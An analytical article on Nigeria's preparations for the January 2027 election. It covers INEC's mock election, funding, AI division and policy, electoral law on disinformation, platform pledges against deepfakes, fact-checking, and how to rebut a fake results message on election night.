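The Socio-Economic Rights and Accountability Project (SERAP), a Nigerian campaign group, sent INEC a freedom of information request on 28 November. *Disclose technical reports, cybersecurity audits on BVAS, IReV now, SERAP tells INEC* (Adara, 2026) reports that the group asked for the findings of audits and penetration tests, records of security incidents, and INEC's report on that day's mock election. SERAP threatened legal action if INEC did not answer within seven days, a deadline that passed around the start of this weekend.

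Publishing a full penetration test six weeks before a vote would help attackers, and SERAP accepted that lawful exemptions apply. A much less risky option would be a summary with the auditor's name, the dates, how many serious faults the testers found, and how many of them INEC had fixed.

### What the mock election tested

INEC first described the mock election as a possibility in July, announced it on 12 November and held it on 28 November. In September, Amupitan had spoken of testing accreditation, transmission and results viewing under conditions similar to election day. The exercise covered all three, but turnout was very low.

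The Sun found that the devices and the portal mostly worked, but officials in Kaduna were absent for hours and materials reached parts of Enugu and Imo late. At one school in Kano, none of the 2,148 registered voters had voted by 10 a.m. At two other units in the city, eight of 736 and four of 546 had voted. Amupitan said a monthly sanitation exercise, when residents stay at home to clean, may have kept people away.

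Checking eight people in a morning does not test how a device copes with a queue. The low turnout matters less for the upload test, since a photograph of a result sheet is about the same size whether the sheet records eight votes or 400. Uploads still caused trouble. Yiaga Africa found that some devices failed to scan and send result sheets even after repeated attempts, Premium Times reported, and an official in Kano told The Sun that one machine had gone back to headquarters because it kept reporting a wrong password.

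The African Democratic Congress examined 37,712 mock result sheets, about two for each participating polling unit, according to allAfrica. The real vote on 16 January should produce almost 532,000. If the party looked at most of what INEC uploaded, the trial put about 7% of the election-night load on the portal. Even three sheets from every participating unit would have been only 10%.

The party complained that the images had no visible metadata, which records when a photograph was taken and on what device. Missing metadata doesn't show tampering, because many websites strip it from images automatically. But publishing the time stamps that EveryVotes requested after the Osun election would help the public judge such complaints, and INEC could do so without exposing anything sensitive.

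### The budget

On 26 June, Premium Times' *INEC yet to receive budgeted funds for 2027 general elections* (2026) put the proposed election budget at 873.78 billion naira and reported that none of it had arrived. A week later, according to Babalola's *2027 elections* (2026), Haruna, the national commissioner, said INEC now had about 500 billion naira (about 57% of the proposal). Haruna added that INEC still owed contractors around six billion naira from the last general election.

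On 6 October, with just over 100 days left before the election, Amupitan was still appealing for the rest of the money. In the same speech he praised the government for the "timely release" of funds, although the remaining money was late. He said the funds already released had helped to pay for election technology, and the 57,000 new accreditation devices suggest that preparations for equipment are in reasonable shape.

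He also said that crowded electoral activities had prevented him from overhauling INEC's technology as he had wanted. INEC has therefore improved the system it used in 2023 rather than replacing it. In the reports of their remarks, neither man gives a figure for rapid response or media literacy, so it is unclear whether those two proposals are funded.

### The AI division

INEC approved the creation of an AI division at a regular weekly meeting, as Akinwale's *INEC Approves Creation of AI Division* (2025) reported at the time. *INEC Establishes Artificial Intelligence Division to Boost Electoral Integrity* (Ojuasha, 2025) dates that meeting to Thursday 22 May 2025. Eighteen months later, in late November, allAfrica carried a report announcing that INEC "has established" the division to tackle misinformation and manipulated content.

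The original announcement was mostly about running elections. The division, part of the information and communications technology department, was to coordinate INEC's technology spending through "centralised AI governance", according to Ibrahim. It would also support decision-making, risk management and voter engagement. Nairametrics quoted INEC as promising "predictive analytics, automation, and intelligent safeguards". The division was also meant from the start to reduce the harm AI could do to elections, but by November 2026 INEC was presenting this as the division's main purpose.

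These are the functions of an internal office, such as advising and analysing, and none of them gives it the power to punish the person who wrote a post or make a platform remove it. The November report gives no staff numbers and no example of a fake that the division has caught. Jide Ololajulo, a commentator in Abuja, was unsure whether INEC employed any AI specialists, and in *2027 Polls and AI-mediated Threats* (Ololajulo, 2026) he urged it to hire some if it had none. The division may have grown quietly since then, but INEC has given the public little reason to expect much from it on election night.

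### The unfinished AI policy

INEC held a workshop in Lagos on 16 March 2026 to develop a framework for its own use of AI. Seven months later, allAfrica reported that the commission was still developing one. INEC then committed at the AI and Democracy Forum in October to finishing the framework and adopting a binding principle of human oversight.

INEC may already have some rules on AI. EconoTimes' *Nigeria’s Election AI Policy Requires Human Verification Mechanisms* (2026) reported that INEC requires human checks and audit trails for AI used in elections, and a formal report after any pilot before it extends the system nationwide. This could describe a draft, or interim rules that the final framework will absorb. If the reporting requirement is in force, it ought to apply to any software that reads figures from result sheets, and INEC should have a pilot report it could publish.

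A former INEC commissioner told the October forum that INEC should publish clear rules before it uses AI in managing results, according to Premium Times. INEC has already described such uses, and officials will be handling results in six weeks. If the software flags a correct result sheet as suspicious in January and there is no published rule, a party agent can't know whether the presiding officer may overrule the flag, how long that should take or who must record it. Dakuku Peterside, a columnist cited by EconoTimes, wants voters to have a timely way to challenge such errors, which a promise of human oversight does not provide by itself.

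### What the law punishes

Amupitan explained the Electoral Act 2026 to broadcasters in April. According to Trust Radio, he said it requires equal airtime for all parties and allows fines of up to five million naira for media organisations that don't comply, as well as prison terms for the officers responsible. The Act also imposes a 24-hour "media blackout" before election day and makes hate speech and inflammatory content a crime.

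The rules he described do not mention AI or deepfakes. Prosecutors may not need them to, because the rules cover lies about candidates and inflammatory content however they are produced. It would be harder to prove who made a recording and whether the person who shared it knew it was false.

In 2025, TechCabal judged that Nigerian law had not caught up with the use of AI in elections. It cited section 123 of the Electoral Act 2022, which made it an offence to publish false statements about a candidate's character, punishable by a fine of 100,000 naira (then about $65), six months in prison or both. The new Act has replaced that one, so the section number and penalty may not apply in 2027. The offence also did not clearly cover fabricated results, because someone who invents a state's vote total has not necessarily lied about a candidate's character. A prosecutor would need a different charge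 in that case.

At the same exchange rate, the maximum fine for a broadcaster would be about $3,250. That could hurt a community radio station, but a national campaign could easily pay it for a friendly broadcaster. Amupitan admitted that regulators enforce the rules weakly, that stations sell airtime commercially, and that incumbents dominate coverage.

The blackout also restricts campaigning on regulated media just when a late fake would do the most damage, but leaves WhatsApp groups unaffected. In Slovakia in 2023, the fake recording of Michal Šimečka appeared during a similar blackout required by law. If a cloned voice of a Nigerian candidate spreads on 15 January, broadcasters unsure of the rules may hesitate to air his denial. INEC could tell stations now whether they may report during the blackout that a recording is false.

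### Prosecution and the press

Ololajulo argues that people who deliberately create falsehoods should face sanctions, and that Nigeria should pass a law against AI-driven disinformation if it lacks one. He has a point, because a fact-check doesn't punish the forger, while seeing others imprisoned might deter someone from cloning a voice to announce that an election has been cancelled. TechCabal reports that the Philippine election commission required candidates to disclose their use of AI and treated deepfakes as an electoral offence in the May 2025 vote.

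Nigeria could already use the Cybercrimes Act of 2015, a broad law that covers the spread of malicious information online. Critics say its scope and procedure are unclear, and TechCabal reports that it has been used to silence people who criticised officials and companies. Olorunyomi made the same complaint in his September lecture. Hamza Ibrahim, who leads content moderation work at the Centre for Information Technology and Development, a Nigerian NGO, told TechCabal that regulation in the region is sometimes "not done honestly".

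The fake Tinubu voice notes of May 2026 show how a prosecution can go wrong even when nobody means to abuse the law. If the police had acted at once on the presidency's demand, they would have arrested Martins Otse, the activist whose video the forger had altered. A new offence of making deepfakes would not have prevented that mistake, which came from identifying the source too hastily.

In September INEC promised not to restrict "legitimate journalism or civic dissent", but it did not define "legitimate". Its conduct has been mixed. In April Amupitan reminded broadcasters about prison terms, and INEC asked law enforcement to trace whoever had created the X account in his name. Impersonating an election official is serious enough to report to the police. But FactCheckHub's journalists had published evidence against INEC's version of events, and a broad investigation could easily have included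 them.

The opposition's distrust of INEC makes any prosecution more delicate. Hours before Amupitan explained the new penalties to broadcasters, opposition leaders including Atiku and Obi marched on INEC's headquarters and accused him of helping the ruling party, which he denied. If the police arrest an opposition supporter in January on INEC's complaint, many people will see the arrest as proof of that accusation, even if the evidence against the supporter is good.

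Edetaen Ojo, director of the campaign group Media Rights Agenda, told a meeting of regulators and civil society groups that measures against disinformation must not become an excuse for suppressing speech, removing content arbitrarily or shutting down the internet, according to Nigeria News Digest's *UNESCO, Regulators Deliberate Information Integrity for 2027 Polls*. Participants discussed the Praia framework, a West African policy on reliable information from a 2025 conference in Cabo Verde. Charles Ebuebu, head of the National Broadcasting Commission, said Nigeria was the first country in the region to start applying the regulators' guide to the framework. Participants were still expected to draw up a plan for applying the guide.

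### The AI and Democracy Forum

The forum met in Abuja from 14 to 16 October, with election officials from Senegal, Kenya, Gambia, Liberia, Sierra Leone and Togo among the guests. Its outcome document, which allAfrica summarised, contains both commitments and requests, and the requests are easy to mistake for commitments.

INEC committed to the AI framework and to using AI to defend its systems against cyberattacks. It proposed an Electoral Information Integrity Coalition of media organisations, editors, fact-checkers, civil society groups and telecommunications operators. The Economic Community of West African States and its network of election commissions promised to finish common guidelines on AI in elections.

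The forum asked more of INEC. It wanted the commission to publish a protocol explaining how officials will capture, process, verify and collate paper result sheets and resolve discrepancies. It also wanted independent audits of the technology before the election and clear accountability for the companies that supply it. When software flags a duplicate voter or an odd result, the forum wanted a person to review the case before anyone deletes a record or rejects a sheet. This is sensible because INEC cleared almost a fifth of the register entries it reviewed after the October display.

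The forum asked parties to adopt a code of conduct on AI and newsrooms to set up digital forensics desks. Parties and newsrooms will face no penalty for ignoring these requests. If candidates signed the code publicly, however, journalists could hold them to it when their supporters post fakes.

### What the technology companies offer

Microsoft made the most specific commitment at the forum, which was to load INEC's final list of candidates into its systems to help stop people from generating misleading images of them. Anyone will be able to test this by asking Microsoft's image tools for a fake picture of a candidate, but a few refusals would not show how well the safeguard works against someone determined to get round it.

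Microsoft's pledge will also cover only part of the problem. People blocked from making a fake with Microsoft's software can use another company's, or run an open model on their own computer. A list of candidates would not include Amupitan or the returning officers, whose faces would be more useful than a candidate's for faking a result. The pledge concerns images, but the best-documented Nigerian fakes this year were voice notes.

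TechCabal describes tools that Google and TikTok have introduced worldwide. Google's SynthID places an invisible watermark in material that its own AI generates, and TikTok automatically labels some synthetic content. A watermark can prove that a picture came from a particular company's model, but a picture without one may still be AI-generated, since most software doesn't add it. TechCabal also mentions the 2024 Tech Accord, a voluntary agreement on deceptive AI in that year's elections. Its signatories included Google, TikTok, X and Meta, which owns WhatsApp.

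The forum's participants asked the platforms for measures they thought Nigeria still lacked: labels on AI-generated political content, more transparent political advertising, better moderation in Nigerian languages and quick responses when someone impersonates a public figure. More transparent advertising would help most with the microtargeting that Amupitan described in September. Moderation in Hausa, Yoruba and Igbo would probably matter more on election night, but because WhatsApp is encrypted, most moderation there is left to the members of each group.

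### Fact-checkers and newsrooms

Fact-checking is the countermeasure with the most evidence behind it. Porter and Wood found in experiments that it reduced false beliefs among Nigerians. It is already in use, and the fact-checkers' coalition published its findings on the day of the Osun vote. But fact-checking is slow, and Fatimah Quadri of FactCheckHub told TechCabal that fact-checkers should therefore be proactive. Some now try to give voters accurate information before a falsehood spreads.

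Local software could help them, though TechCabal's survey of it dates from 2025. MyAIFactChecker, built by the civil society group FactCheckAfrica, assesses written claims within seconds in English, Hausa and Yoruba. At the time of the survey, it could not check audio, images or video. The Center for Collaborative Investigative Journalism was developing ElectionWatch, a tool for finding patterns of misinformation on TikTok and Telegram. In October Yiaga Africa awarded 13 million naira to a proposed tool for verifying observers' reports, according to EconoTimes' *Nigeria’s INEC Sets Human Checks for Election AI Ahead of 2027 Vote* (2026). The sum is small, and the team has little time to build and test the tool before January.

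The Nigerian committee of the International Press Institute, a global network of editors and journalists, put deepfakes on the agenda of its conference in Abuja on 2 December. The Sun reported beforehand that Olorunyomi would give the keynote and that participants would discuss how newsrooms can use AI to detect manipulated content. The committee also wanted closer cooperation with security agencies on journalists' safety. Reporters have mixed feelings about those agencies, which may protect them at a collation centre but may also arrest them under the Cybercrimes Act. The conference may produce better habits by 2031, but a newsroom with no one trained in audio analysis today is unlikely to have an expert by 16 January. It could still agree now with other newsrooms on which expert to call.

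### A false presidential total at 9 p.m.

At 9 p.m. on 16 January, a WhatsApp message could spread claiming that one candidate leads the national count by three million votes, with "97% of polling units, source: IReV". A voice note that sounds like Amupitan could confirm the figures. At that moment, the portal might have 100,000 of the 177,299 presidential sheets, or about 56%.

Anyone can immediately check the message's claim about its source, even though there is no correct total yet to compare its figures with. If 97% of polling units had reported, the portal would have about 172,000 sheets. It has about 100,000, so the figures cannot have come from the source given in the message.

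Adding up the sheets would take far too long. Sixty data clerks fed Yiaga Africa's dashboard in November (Eboesomi, 2026, *Yiaga deploys 347 observers, 60 data clerks for INEC’s mock election exercise*). If each clerk needed two minutes per sheet, the team would enter 1,800 sheets an hour. They could finish a state the size of Osun in about two hours, but 100,000 sheets would take more than two days of nonstop work. Yiaga Africa may well hire more people for January, or use AI to read the sheets.

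The table lists who could respond and what they could respond with. The 2023 times are documented, and the others are rough estimates of what is feasible.

| Who | What they could show | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| INEC | It has declared no result, and how many sheets are on the portal | Within minutes |
| Amupitan | In person, on live television, that he did not record the voice note | Within an hour |
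| Fact-checkers | The portal's count contradicts the message | Within an hour or two |
| Party agents | Their own signed copies of sheets from single polling units | The same evening |
| INEC | How many voters the BVAS devices have accredited | The same night, if it chooses to publish this |
| Yiaga Africa | Estimates of turnout and of each party's share | Turnout perhaps overnight; the shares took four days in 2023 |
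| INEC | The declared national result | Four days in 2023 |

INEC could use the accreditation figures it receives from the devices to disprove an inflated result long before collation ends. Total votes can't exceed the number of accredited voters. Suppose the message's totals add up to 45 million votes, but devices covering nearly all the polling units have accredited 30 million people. INEC could then say that the total is impossible. It would have to state how many devices had reported, because a genuine count could exceed an incomplete accreditation figure.

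INEC's first reply to a false total should contain numbers as well as a denial. It could give the time, the number of sheets uploaded, the share the message claims and the hour of the next update. Staff can write most of this in advance, in Hausa, Yoruba, Igbo, Pidgin and English, and record it as a voice note, since many people will have received the lie that way. Because so few Nigerians trust INEC, it would help if a broadcaster at the national collation centre repeated the reply. An agent of the candidate whom the false total favours would be even more persuasive, if willing to repeat it.

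INEC would also have to choose its words carefully, because a party may be circulating an honest but partial count, as news organisations did in Osun. Calling that count fake would be wrong, and someone would soon prove it. "Undeclared" is accurate whether the count is honest or fake, and INEC can add that the claim of 97% is false.

Several of the other countermeasures wouldn't work against typed figures in a WhatsApp message. The figures carry no watermark, Microsoft's safeguards cover images, and WhatsApp can't read the message to label it. The police might find whoever wrote the message in a week.

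INEC's answer to a false message is weakest if its results portal has stopped updating. Suppose uploads freeze at 100,000 sheets at 8:45 p.m. and the message includes the claim that INEC froze the portal to change the result. The missing sheets would then seem to support that claim. INEC would have to explain the stall at once and say when it would report again, which is much easier if it has warned people beforehand that stalls happen. Observers and newsrooms could help by saving copies of the sheets as they arrive, so that anyone could check later whether any had changed.

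INEC could rehearse all this in an evening, using the invented party names from November so that nobody mistakes the exercise for a real result. The neis.ng affair has already tested its response without warning. INEC knows when its staff first noticed the fake mock results and when they replied, and the public would learn more about its rapid response from those two times than from another speech.
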